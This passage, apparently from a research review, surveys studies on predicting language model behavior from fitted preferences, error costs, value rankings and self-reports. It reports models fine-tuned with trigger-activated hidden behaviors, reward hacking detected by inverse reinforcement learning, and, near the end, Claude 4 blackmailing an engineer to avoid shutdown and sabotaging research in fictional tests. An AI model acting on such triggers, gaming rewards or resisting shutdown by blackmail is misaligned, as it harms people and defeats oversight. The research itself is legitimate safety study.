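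Model C's correlation of 0.64 reflects only a small difference in accuracy. The model scored 88.9% for the least-preferred entities and 89.5% for the most-preferred, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427. Because each accuracy figure averages thousands of questions, accuracy can rise fairly consistently with preference even when the effect is tiny. A forecaster who knew model C's preferences would rank the entities by accuracy roughly correctly but would hardly change the accuracy predicted for each one.

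Refusals on BoolQ were just as mixed. Model C refused more often when the money would go to an entity it ranked low (0.69), while model D refused more often when it would go to one it ranked high (−0.54). Model C was also more likely to object that answering would be cheating when a low-ranked entity would benefit. The competition was the same for every entity, so someone who took that objection at face value would expect it equally often for all of them.

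The agent tasks used only each model's five most-preferred and five least-preferred entities, with five runs for each task and entity. That gives 1,325 runs for each group on GAIA's 53 tasks and 400 on Cybench's 16. If we treat the runs as independent, the difference between the groups has a standard error of roughly 2 percentage points on GAIA and 3 on Cybench, which is too large to detect an effect as small as model C's on BoolQ. The results make a large effect unlikely, and Slama and colleagues warn against concluding more than that.

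They offer two explanations for the weak effects on performance. Training for helpfulness may suppress the influence of preferences when a user needs a correct answer. That influence could then reappear in ambiguous situations or in models with less of that training. Alternatively, the preferences may be associations learned from text that appear when a model ranks or recommends things but have little to do with its effort on a task. These explanations lead to different forecasts for a new situation, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

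### Writing for a preferred outcome

A reading test leaves little room for extra effort, since an answer is either right or wrong. Zhou and Ackerman therefore had their seven models write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. The outcomes that a sponsor would fund came from four domains: saving people of various religions, saving people of various countries, saving animals of various species, and political policies. The researchers fitted each model's utilities separately in each domain, then paired an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking with one from the bottom third. The two prompts in a pair differed only in the outcome.

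Three other language models judged each pair of texts in both orders without seeing the outcomes, and the majority decided. Three control experiments used the same procedure. In the first, both prompts promised funding for a children's hospital, but one also urged the model to make the greatest possible effort. In the second, the prompt described the model as either "world-class" or "skilled" at the task. The third compared a harmful outcome with no outcome, excluding refusals.

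| Share of decided comparisons won by | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, against low-ranked | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Urging, against no urging | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class", against "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against none | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

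The preferred outcome won clearly in none of the 28 combinations of model and task. Urging won clearly in 25 of them, so the judges could tell better work from worse and the tasks left room for better work. Harmful outcomes lowered the quality, so the models did not ignore the sentence about the sponsor.

The texts themselves changed in the same way. Urging made incident reports about 66 words longer and their proposed actions more concrete, and it made translations more fluent. No measured feature differed between high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes once Zhou and Ackerman corrected for the number of features they tested.

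The 95% interval around 51.2% is 48.7% to 53.6%, so a small effect is still possible. Because the judges declared a tie in more than half of the 8,400 comparisons, even at the top of the interval the preferred side would win only about three more comparisons in every hundred than it lost.

### Why the outcomes may have had no effect

Zhou and Ackerman checked whether the models were already writing as well as they could. Texts written for high-ranked outcomes won 48.6% of comparisons with texts from the prompt without urging. Texts written with urging easily beat texts from that same prompt, so the models had room to improve.

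This answers the part of the objection about ability. It is less convincing about willingness, because urging is an instruction, and models are trained to follow instructions. Mentioning an outcome that a sponsor might fund is not an instruction. A model that had learned to do equally good work for every user would show exactly this pattern, whatever it preferred. Which explanation is right makes little difference when forecasting a model's ordinary work for a user, but it would matter in situations where that training has less influence.

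On some tasks, trying harder may not raise scores at all. In a check on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the models solved 57.7% of problems when offered a high-ranked outcome, 59.5% when offered a low-ranked one and 57.3% with no incentive. Ackerman says that strong urging didn't raise scores on that test either, so the null result is weak evidence about preferences. The same could be true of the agent tasks in the study by Slama and colleagues.

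Another objection is that the scenario looks fake. An essay competition is unlikely to save a thousand lives, and a model that doesn't believe in the prize has no reason to work for it. Ackerman replies that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did change the writing, and that when the models reasoned before writing, they treated the prize as real much more often than they doubted it. The second reply is stronger. The effect of the harmful outcomes shows only that the models read about them, since a model might write a worse essay after reading about a repugnant project even if it took the whole scenario for fiction.

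The difference in utility may also have been too small to matter, in which case larger differences should have produced more wins. Zhou and Ackerman sorted the comparisons into ten groups by the size of the difference. The win rate was 49.6% in the group with the smallest differences and 57.3% in the group with the largest, but it went up and down in between. Each additional unit of utility multiplied the odds of winning by 1.03, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.14. The models also did not write better to save 1,000 people than when nothing was at stake.

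According to Ackerman, the 57.3% comes entirely from the policy domain, where models seem to have written worse for policies they ranked very low, much as they did for harmful outcomes. A fitted utility might therefore help predict where a model will hold back, even if it can't predict where the model will try harder. But this is one group out of ten, picked out after the fact, so it needs to be tested in another experiment before it counts as a finding.

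Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences of this kind do not act as incentives, and that the disturbing ones, such as valuing some nationalities above others, are not necessarily a safety concern. The first conclusion fits their data well, at least for these models and for outcomes attached to writing tasks. The second depends on the task. If Slama and colleagues' results extend to other subjects, a model that ranks one country's people above another's could give biased advice on where to send aid, even if it writes equally well whichever country benefits.

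### Choosing a task and doing it well

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this conclusion. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. In separate sessions, the models chose which of two tasks to do. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher on average than the other. The ratings also correlated at 0.33 to 0.41 with the quality of the work, as judged by a language model.

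The choices support the claim that these self-reports predict behavior, but only the behavior of choosing a task. The models expected to carry out the task they chose, but the researchers stopped them before they began. The correlation with quality is harder to interpret because the tasks differ so much. One was to count from 1 to 1 billion, which no model will do well, however motivated it says it is. Ackerman similarly points out that a model's report of how much it would like to do a task may partly be a prediction of how well it will do it. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task fixed and changing only the consequences of success.

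Nahum and colleagues also ran such a test, placing a sentence before a task, such as a promise of $1,000 for completing it successfully, and leaving the task unchanged. The promise made models considerably more likely to choose the task. But promises, encouragement and similar sentences improved the quality of the work only in some models, and not consistently. Sentences that described the task as pointless reliably lowered effort and quality, though one of them was close to an instruction, since it told the model there was no point in trying hard.

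The two studies' results therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both studies, promising a good outcome did not reliably improve the work, and some prompts made it worse. The promise of $1,000 predictably changed which task a model chose, but it poorly predicted how well the model would do the task.

The results of Slama and colleagues follow the same pattern. The model's preferences predicted its advice best when it again had to pick between two entities, somewhat less well when it had to divide money, and less well still when the measure was how often it refused. They barely predicted how many questions it would answer correctly, likely because advice and preference questions both require the model to evaluate the same things, while a question about a passage has a correct answer that doesn't depend on who gets the prize.

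But preferences inferred from choices don't always predict choices in other tasks. Abels and colleagues used 15 standard tests from economics to measure how models weigh their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Most of the tests isolate one of these concerns. The models then played three games in which the concerns conflict and the result depends on a partner. The preferences measured in the tests didn't consistently predict the models' moves in the games. A model might favor the environment when nothing else is at stake but put its own payoff first when it can't have both. Preferences inferred from play in one game did have some predictive value in the other two.

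## Objectives fitted to a model's observed decisions

Most of the pairwise studies asked models to choose between outcomes that were certain to happen if chosen. An assistant usually has to act without knowing the outcome, so its decisions depend on both how likely it considers each outcome and how much it cares about it. A doctor who orders a scan may think a tumor is likely, or may think it unlikely but dread missing one. A forecaster has to separate these two explanations to infer an objective from such decisions. Yamin and colleagues do this by asking the model for its probabilities and using its decisions to infer only how bad it considers each outcome.

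### Fitting the costs of a diagnosis

The four tasks are to diagnose structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and colic in crying infants. In one query, the model reads a short description of a patient and gives the probability that the patient has the condition. In a separate query about the same patient, it answers whether it can decide and what it would decide if it had to. An answer that it can't decide counts as deferring. Each case thus gives a probability $p$ and one of three actions: diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer.

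Let a false positive cost $c_{FP}$, a false negative $c_{FN}$ and a deferral $c_D$. The expected costs of the three actions are

$$L_{\text{diagnose}} = (1-p)\,c_{FP}, \qquad L_{\text{rule out}} = p\,c_{FN}, \qquad L_{\text{defer}} = c_D$$

The multinomial logit model, which economists commonly use to describe choices, gives action $a$ the probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{-L_a}}{e^{-L_{\text{diagnose}}} + e^{-L_{\text{rule out}}} + e^{-L_{\text{defer}}}}$$

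This is the Boltzmann rule with costs in place of utilities and β set to 1. The researchers then search for the three costs that make the model's recorded decisions most probable. Because the value of β is arbitrary, only the ratios between the costs are meaningful.

Suppose the fitted costs are 5 for a false positive, 20 for a false negative and 2 for a deferral. For a patient with a 30% probability of illness, the expected costs are 3.5 for diagnosing, 6 for ruling out and 2 for deferring. The forecast is then an 81% chance that the model defers, an 18% chance that it diagnoses the illness and a 1% chance that it rules the illness out. An agent that always took the action with the lowest expected cost would rule the illness out when its probability was below 10%, defer between 10% and 60%, and diagnose above 60%.

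Without the option to defer, such an agent would diagnose whenever $p$ is above $c_{FP}/(c_{FP}+c_{FN})$. If missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, this threshold is 0.2. Suppose the model acts on that ratio but gives a ratio of nine when asked. A forecaster who relied on the answer would use a threshold of 0.1 and wrongly predict a diagnosis for every patient with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.2.

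### How well the costs match the decisions

To score a set of costs, Yamin and colleagues used the probability the model had given for each patient to find the action with the lowest expected cost, then counted how often the model had chosen that action. They scored both the fitted costs and the costs the models stated themselves, either for the task in general or for each patient. Fitted costs matched 61% to 82% of decisions, and stated costs matched 24% to 60%. The averages in parentheses in the table exclude the diabetes task.

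| Model | Fitted costs | Costs stated for the task | Costs stated for each patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82% (77%) | 24% (32%) | 28% (37%) |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75% (73%) | 58% (64%) | 58% (65%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% (66%) | 41% (44%) | 32% (40%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% (57%) | 55% (59%) | 60% (67%) |

Without diabetes, the advantage of the fitted costs shrinks for every model and reverses for Llama. In four of the 16 combinations of model and task, at least one set of stated costs matched the decisions better than the fitted costs did. This can happen because the fitting procedure maximizes the probability of the decisions, not the number of exact matches.

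Yamin and colleagues computed these figures by scoring the fitted costs on the same decisions they had used to fit them, and they describe no held-out cases. This probably inflates the match only slightly, since three numbers can't overfit a couple of hundred patients by much.

Near-constant behavior is a bigger problem. Suppose a model defers for 98 patients out of 100. A deferral cost close to zero will match all 98 decisions, almost regardless of the other two costs. Always forecasting deferral will match them too, without any costs or probabilities. Yamin and colleagues report that several fitted deferral costs were near zero because the models almost always deferred. On diabetes, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched its fitted costs in 98.6% of decisions and its stated costs in 0.0%. We would expect such extreme figures if the model nearly always took one action and the stated costs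 never favored it. Yamin and colleagues don't report how often a forecast of each model's most common decision would have been right, so it is unclear how much the fitted costs improve on that forecast.

The comparison is also a somewhat unfair test of the stated costs. The researchers asked the model what the relative costs of the errors *should* be, not which costs it applies. They also described deferral as sending the patient for further testing, but in the decision query they asked only whether the model could decide. A model might consider further tests expensive and still answer that it can't tell from a few lines of description whether someone has diabetes.

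Even an excellent match would help little in forecasting the model's decision about the next patient under the same prompt, because the forecaster has to ask the model for a probability first and could just as easily ask for the decision. Fitted costs would be more useful if they still held after conditions changed.

### Forecasting the effect of a new prompt

Yamin and colleagues tried telling the model which costs to apply and, separately, giving it a probability of illness estimated from data. They measured how much each change reduced the total cost of the model's decisions, given the patients' true conditions, and compared the reduction with two calculations.

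| What the new prompt added | Correlation with a forecast that uses only decisions made before the change | Correlation with a calculation that uses costs refitted after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Costs to apply | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Probability of illness | −0.26 | 0.75 |

The forecast for the first row assumes that the model will keep its probabilities and adopt the costs in the prompt. The fitted costs are used only to reconstruct the old decisions, which were already on record. The correlation of 0.56 is therefore mainly evidence that models tend to follow instructions about costs, not that their own objective carries over. Costs refitted after the change had usually moved toward the specified ratios, but many fell short or overshot. For GPT-5, they moved in the wrong direction in one of eight settings with high reasoning and one of four with minimal reasoning.

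Supplying a probability directly tests the fitted costs, because the forecast keeps them and changes only the probability. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was slightly negative, apparently because the new prompt also changed the costs. When models saw an explicit probability, they made more diagnoses and deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen.

Suppose a model has fitted penalties of 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.05 for a deferral. These imply that it will defer at any probability of illness between about 1% and 95%. If the model's own estimate is 60% and the prompt supplies 30%, the forecast is that it will defer either way. If it instead diagnoses the patient because the prompt gave it a number, the forecast is wrong.

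The researchers calculated the correlations of 0.91 and 0.75 by refitting the costs to the decisions the models made after the change, so the correlations are not forecasts. Anyone who has those decisions can measure the gain directly. The high correlations do show that three costs summarize the new decisions well. To make a forecast, a researcher could fit the new costs on some patients and predict the decisions for others, or use several cost prompts to learn how far a model typically moves and then predict its response to a new one.

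Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, also found that fitted objectives depend on the prompt. The models chose what a speaker would tell someone whose cake, for example, deserved one star out of five. They had eight options, which were four descriptive words and their negations. The researchers fitted weights for being informative, for making the listener feel good, and for the impression the speaker makes. When a prompt told the models to be informative or kind, the fitted weights generally shifted in ways that made sense, and by more than people's weights do under similar instructions.

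On held-out answers, the fitted weights had a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly drawn weights, which are a weak baseline. The held-out answers came from the same mix of prompts as the answers used for fitting, so the result supports forecasts for familiar instructions but not for new ones.

### Whether models act on the probabilities they state

Fitting costs in this way assumes that the model acts on the probability it states. Suppose a model with a cost ratio of four acts on 0.2 whenever it states 0.1. The fitted ratio will then be nine. Under the same prompt, the errors in the stated probability and the fitted ratio cancel, so the forecasts are still right. If the prompt supplies the probability, the model may act on that exact number, and the errors would then no longer cancel. Yamin and colleagues found that random errors of about 10% in the stated probabilities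 changed the fitted ratios by at most 2.5%, but that check doesn't cover a consistent distortion like this one.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption on the same tasks and models without fitting any costs. If a stated probability includes everything the model has inferred about a patient's illness, the model's decision should add no information about whether the patient is ill. The decision did add information in all 16 combinations of model and task. Knowing it reduced the error in predicting the illness by 15% on average for Llama and by about 5% to 6% for the other models. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, the reduction was 0.00%, another sign that its decisions there hardly varied.

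*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also found a fairly close link between stated probabilities and decisions. Models decided whether to take on contracts, and their decisions were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported. The utility functions fitted to these decisions all increased with profit, as a rational agent's should.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran the kind of held-out test that the cost-fitting study lacks. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: patients who might have kidney disease, players in the deception game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the models had to predict. Three questions asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. For 12 of the decisions, the prompt specified the trade-off as a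 probability threshold, a ratio of error costs or the odds of a bet. For example, cost ratios of 2, 4, 9 and 19 are equivalent to thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

Their statistical model gives each case a single number $z$, the model's inferred degree of belief. If $P$ is the probability of a "yes" decision and $\tau$ the threshold implied by the prompt, then

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\left(\log\frac{z}{1-z} - \log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

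The constants $a$ and $b$ are the same for all prompts. If $a$ is 0 and $b$ is large, the model nearly always answers "yes" when its belief is above the specified threshold and "no" when it is below.

Smolin and Wilder fitted the constants on two ways of expressing the trade-off and predicted decisions under the third. They did the same with domains, and then held out a domain and a way of expressing the trade-off together. For the most capable models, the forecasts explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in decisions. Explaining variation is harder than achieving a high match rate, because always predicting the average would explain none of it. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

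GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model shown, used thresholds close to those in the prompts. Smaller models often responded differently to equivalent prompts, for instance by requiring a higher probability when the decision was worded as a bet. So when a prompt states the costs clearly, we can forecast a capable model's decisions fairly well from those costs and the model's stated probability. This works better than the earlier results with specified costs would suggest, perhaps because some of the models are newer or because these prompts offered no option to defer. These results don't show that the costs a model applies when none are specified would carry over to a new prompt.

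A stated probability also depends partly on the reasoning that led to it. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each round of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a case came from differences between the rounds. Probabilities generally predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning, so forecasts will probably be less accurate when the probability and the decision come from separate runs.

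### Value rankings from chat answers

In open conversation, a forecaster first needs a list of values that might influence the model's decisions, whereas in a diagnosis the errors that might matter are fairly obvious. Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026) used 3,302 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations and ranked them separately for each model. They describe the work as an interim note on a topic they explored only lightly.

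Hua and colleagues took their 43,960 questions from *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), for which Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 scenarios that set values against each other and analyzed the responses of 12 frontier models. In one question, a volunteer on a cold case asks how to recover deleted files from a suspect's hard drive, which sets "legal justice" against "experience sharing". Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical guidance and recommended leaving the job to police experts. Its answer scored 2 out of 6 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing, so legal justice won. The model writes its own answer to these questions, whereas in AIRiskDilemmas it picks an action from a list.

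Hua and colleagues treated each question as a contest between two values and fitted a Bradley–Terry score to every value, with an extra term for questions worded to favor one side. They repeated the fit 50 times, each time using a random 90% of the questions to predict the winners in the other 10%. Held-out accuracy was 88.1% for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 63.9% for GPT-4o, 62.6% for o3 and 62.4% for o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing. Each value appears in only about 27 contests on average, which limits how precisely it can be ranked.

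Some contests may be easy to predict for any model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, ranks "ethical negligence" and "manipulation" near the bottom, as most assistants probably would. But the rankings of Claude and Grok are negatively correlated, so a ranking averaged over many models could not have predicted both well. The fitted values seem to contain information specific to each model, at least for these two.

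Hua and colleagues used Petri to test whether the rankings hold in longer conversations. Petri is an open-source tool in which one AI agent probes another over many turns and a grader scores the transcript. The researchers chose 20 pairs of values for which the rankings predicted strong preferences and large differences between models, and ran each pair four times on the four models with high held-out accuracy. Within each model, the value that ranked higher also scored higher in the conversations more often than expected by chance, though the match was weaker for GPT-4.1-mini.

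The size of the predicted preference may explain that weaker match. Grok-4's scores for "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint" differ by 7.10, which implies that dramatic craft should win 99.9% of contests. For GPT-4.1-mini they differ by only 1.73, which implies 85%. The rankings were less reliable for predicting which of two models would favor a value more strongly, working for some pairs but not others. A forecaster might therefore use a large difference in one model's scores to predict its priorities in a longer conversation, but should be more careful about using the rankings to compare models.

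The rankings largely failed to predict refusals. Hua and colleagues wrote ten questions that models might refuse, then rewrote them to appeal to values that a particular model ranked highly. For example, a request for insults about female drivers was rewritten to appeal to "academic excellence", which Grok-4 ranks highly. Across all models, the rewrites didn't reduce refusals. In a second set of questions, generated by Claude, Grok-4 accepted more when they appealed to its preferred values (p = 0.02), but this could be chance because the study made several comparisons. Hua and colleagues suggest that training can instill something like hard rules that override other values. If so, a ranking fitted to ordinary conversations will give wrong forecasts wherever such a rule applies.

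### Inverse reinforcement learning on language models

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a separate network that scores its answers. Researchers who know this reward can check how much of it they can recover from the trained model's behavior. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Insights from the Inverse* with two very small Pythia models, of 70 and 410 million parameters, that they had trained to avoid toxic language. They fitted a reward that scored each trained model's non-toxic outputs higher than toxic outputs from before training.

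The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. When the researchers retrained the original small model with the recovered reward, 4.1% of its outputs on one test were toxic, compared with 4.2% after training with the real reward and 5.6% before either kind of training. Because they had decided in advance to compare toxic with non-toxic text, the experiment shows that the method can recover a known objective but does not show that it can discover an unknown one.

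As the theory predicts, many different rewards fitted about equally well. The researchers saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting, and eight of these classified toxicity with similar success. Some mainly penalized toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) deals with this ambiguity by using Bayes' theorem to estimate a distribution of plausible rewards.

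Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to a larger model, Llama-2-7B. Their aim was to detect reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores by exploiting flaws in its training reward, for example by writing longer answers without making them better. Their method compares the model before and after training. If $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi_E$ the trained one, the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is, up to its overall scale,

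$$R(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_E(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. If training made one answer eight times as likely and another answer to the same prompt twice as likely, their rewards differ by log 4, or about 1.4. To estimate the reward, Beigi and colleagues trained a network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set that also contained four answers from the original.

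This formula gives a reward for any change in behavior, even one that serves no goal. Its value for forecasting depends on whether the network's scores are also accurate for answers it wasn't trained on. Beigi and colleagues tested the method with five known reward models. The rank correlation between recovered and real rewards was 0.81 to 0.89, and the same answer scored higher under both in 84% to 88% of pairs.

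They also trained new copies of the original model with the recovered rewards. GPT-4 then compared the copies' answers with those of the trained model. A copy as good as the trained model should win half the time.

| How the copy was made | Share of comparisons won against the trained model |
|---|---|
| No further training | 18.2% |
| Imitating the trained model's answers | 38.5% |
| Training on the recovered reward | 48.1% |
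| Direct preference optimization | 49.6% |

Direct preference optimization trains the copy to favor the trained model's answers over the original's, without fitting a separate reward. It worked slightly better than the recovered reward, so most of the improvement over imitation probably comes from comparing the two models' answers, not from having an explicit objective. Beigi and colleagues wanted a reward they could break down into parts, and were not trying to beat this method. They did not test whether the recovered reward predicts behavior in a new situation better than a copy does, which is where an inferred goal could in theory have an advantage.

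To look for reward hacking, the researchers split the recovered reward into features and picked out those that were unusually strong in answers known to be hacked. The combined score of these features ranked a hacked answer above a normal one 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 58% to 79% for the original reward and simple rules such as answer length. But the method requires perhaps 100 to 500 labeled examples of a given kind of hacking, so it is of limited use for finding kinds that nobody has anticipated.

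## Models whose tendencies were trained in and are known

Researchers can also test other forecasts with the design of the toxicity experiments, in which the real reward was known. They train a tendency or a value into a model, ask the model about itself or predict its behavior from that value, and compare the result with what they trained in.

An ordinary model can describe itself accurately just by describing what most assistants do, so its accuracy is weak evidence of self-knowledge. But a trained-in tendency can be so odd that hardly any other model has it. If a model correctly reports that it sometimes switches to French in the middle of English conversations, that report can't have come from general knowledge about assistants.

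The researchers know for certain how they trained the model, but it may not have learned what they intended, as with the CoinRun agents. They still have to run the model to confirm that it has the tendency they meant to install.

### Whether models can report what they learned

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that followed a policy without stating it. In some cases, the models could then describe the policy when asked. For instance, a model trained on logs of an assistant giving in to insistent customers might call itself lenient, even though that word never appears in the logs.

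Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, studied tendencies that mostly appear only under a narrow condition. Earlier research had found self-reports to be much worse for such tendencies. They used eight fine-tuned versions of the open model Qwen3-14B. One replied in French whenever the prompt contained a rare marker. Another learned to put poisonous ingredients in fish recipes, and also gave dangerous advice on other questions that mentioned the sea. A third learned to answer trivia questions wrongly and began giving false answers to other direct questions. The eighth was a control with no hidden behavior.

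The models generally did not report these behaviors by default, so Kutsyk and Zieliński trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each model. They averaged the model's internal activations over prompts from its fine-tuning data and subtracted the average over ordinary prompts, which gave a direction that should represent the learned behavior. The adapter keeps the activations close to that direction while the model answers general questions about itself. Another term in the training objective keeps the model describing the behavior in plain English, since it might otherwise display the behavior instead, for example by answering in French.

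Each model answered each of 100 questions five times. A question counted as a hit if at least one of the five answers described the installed behavior. The average hit rate was 66%, compared with 39% for introspection adapters, an earlier method that trains one adapter on many models with known behaviors and then applies it to new models. Answers described a wrong behavior 29% of the time with the new method and 59% with the earlier one.

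The hit rate is lenient, since 67% of questions would count as hits if each answer had an independent 20% chance of being correct. Someone who didn't already know the truth would also have to separate the correct reports from the wrong ones. Confidence wouldn't help them do this, because the introspection adapter described a wrong behavior in at least 99% of answers for two of the models.

The scoring also ignored the condition that triggers the behavior, so a report of switching to French counted as correct even if it didn't mention the marker. A forecaster with only that report would know what the model might do but not when to expect it.

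Still, the reports seem to reflect what the model has learned, not just the data used to build the adapter. Kutsyk and Zieliński built adapters for five stages in the training of the French-switching model. At the first two stages, when the marker had little or no effect on the model's language, at most 8% of questions produced a correct report. At the later stages, when the marker usually triggered French, more than half did. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behavior likewise adjusted their predictions after that behavior changed.

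Some reports also went beyond the training examples. For the model trained on wrong trivia answers, a language-model judge classified 420 of 500 answers as describing a general habit of saying false things, not just particular false statements. That number is probably too high, because independent raters accepted only about 30% of a sample of such labels from several models.

### Why an unplanned tendency may be harder to report

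Kutsyk and Zieliński cite research showing that fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can act like adding a constant vector to a model's activations. If the change works this way, it is also present when someone asks the model about itself, and it can influence the answer. In the same research, models' self-reports got worse when a trigger controlled the behavior, as we would expect if the change has little effect without the trigger.

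An unplanned tendency that develops over a long training run on many kinds of data may leave no such simple trace. The developer also has no dataset that isolates it, and so has nothing to contrast with ordinary prompts. Models also receive a lot of training in how to describe themselves, which Kutsyk and Zieliński expect to favor standard answers about being helpful and harmless.

Knowing the installed behavior in advance also helps. The judge compared each report with a written description of it, which a developer looking for an unknown tendency would not have.

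The dangerous advice and the false answers are a partial counterexample. The training data did not target behavior that broad, yet the adapters often reported it correctly. But both behaviors came from short training on a single dataset, so they probably left the same kind of trace as an intended behavior. Success in these experiments is therefore weak evidence that the adapters could report tendencies that arise gradually during a model's main training.

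### Changing stated values and measuring behavior elsewhere

A developer could also train a value into a model and check whether its behavior follows. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) did this with a questionnaire in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*. They wrote 594 statements expressing Schwartz's ten values and had three small open models rate each one from 1 to 6. To lower one value, they fine-tuned a model to rate that value's statements 1 while keeping its original ratings for the other nine values. They trained a control model the same way but left all its ratings unchanged.

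They then measured the models' judgments of posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, someone refuses to lend money to a struggling friend because the loan could put them back in financial difficulty. A model that puts less weight on security should be more likely to judge the writer in the wrong. GPT-4o labeled each post with the value at stake and the verdict that would be more likely from a model less committed to that value. Two people checked 290 of the labels and found them generally reasonable.

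The score for each post adds up changes in the probabilities of the three possible verdicts:

$$G = \Delta p_{\text{expected}} - \Delta p_{\text{opposite}} + 0.5\,\Delta p_{\text{remaining}}$$

When probability moves directly from the opposite verdict to the expected one, $G$ is twice the amount moved, so a shift of 10 percentage points gives a $G$ of 20 points.

| Model | Average drop in ratings of the lowered value, on new statements | Average score $G$ | Equivalent direct shift between verdicts |
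|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 2.26 | 5.1 points | 2.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.39 | 10.6 points | 5.3 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.57 | 18.5 points | 9.3 points |

The ratings dropped by similar amounts in all three models, but the verdicts shifted more than three times as far in Qwen as in Falcon. Ratings of the other nine values changed by 0.18 to 0.56 on average. The direction of the shift was easier to predict than its size. Seven values had enough posts, and the verdicts moved in the expected direction in 17 of the 21 combinations of value and model. Lowering security shifted Qwen's verdicts by 61 points, while lowering conformity moved the verdicts slightly the wrong way in every model.

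The wording of the statements explains part of this. Most of the conformity statements described following rules and showing restraint. When Nie and colleagues rewrote them to describe taking action, the score became positive in all three models but stayed below 4 points. They made the opposite change to the statements for three other values, and the scores fell every time. Qwen's universalism score fell from 15 points to −12. A forecaster who knew only that training had lowered the model's rating of universalism would not have known which way its verdicts would move.

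Judging someone else's conduct is still closer to giving an opinion than to acting, so Nie and colleagues also ran the models in text adventure games that record points, harmful acts and power-seeking. Lowering how much the models valued achievement reduced both their points and their overall violations in all three. Lowering how much they valued power had mixed effects, and Llama's power-seeking score rose. The statements about power mostly described legitimate influence, wealth and recognition, while the games' power-seeking score covers a broader range of acts.

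The abstract of an earlier version, *Survey-to-Behavior* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025), reported substantial shifts in behavior and did not mention these exceptions. The revised results support the more limited conclusion that training a model to give different answers about a value can change its behavior, but that the new answers poorly predict how much. The results also don't show that an ordinary model's questionnaire answers predict its behavior, because the same training changed both the answers and the behavior.

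### How far trained values reach

Developers usually train values into a model with much more than a questionnaire. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models to follow a constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and act. Forecasting from intended values means assuming that Claude will do what the constitution implies, including in situations that the training didn't cover.

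That forecast would have failed for Claude 4 in some fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent reads in a company's emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models sometimes blackmailed the engineer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on patterns from its original training text, which includes science fiction about dangerous AIs. Models also misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

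The researchers trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured misbehavior in three dilemmas involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Tokens of training data | Average misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | 3% |
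| A larger set of these improved answers | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks to them, which is quite different from an agent deciding whether to blackmail someone. Yet this dataset worked as well as one 28 times larger that closely resembled the test. Its success depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the last step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, misbehavior was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training.

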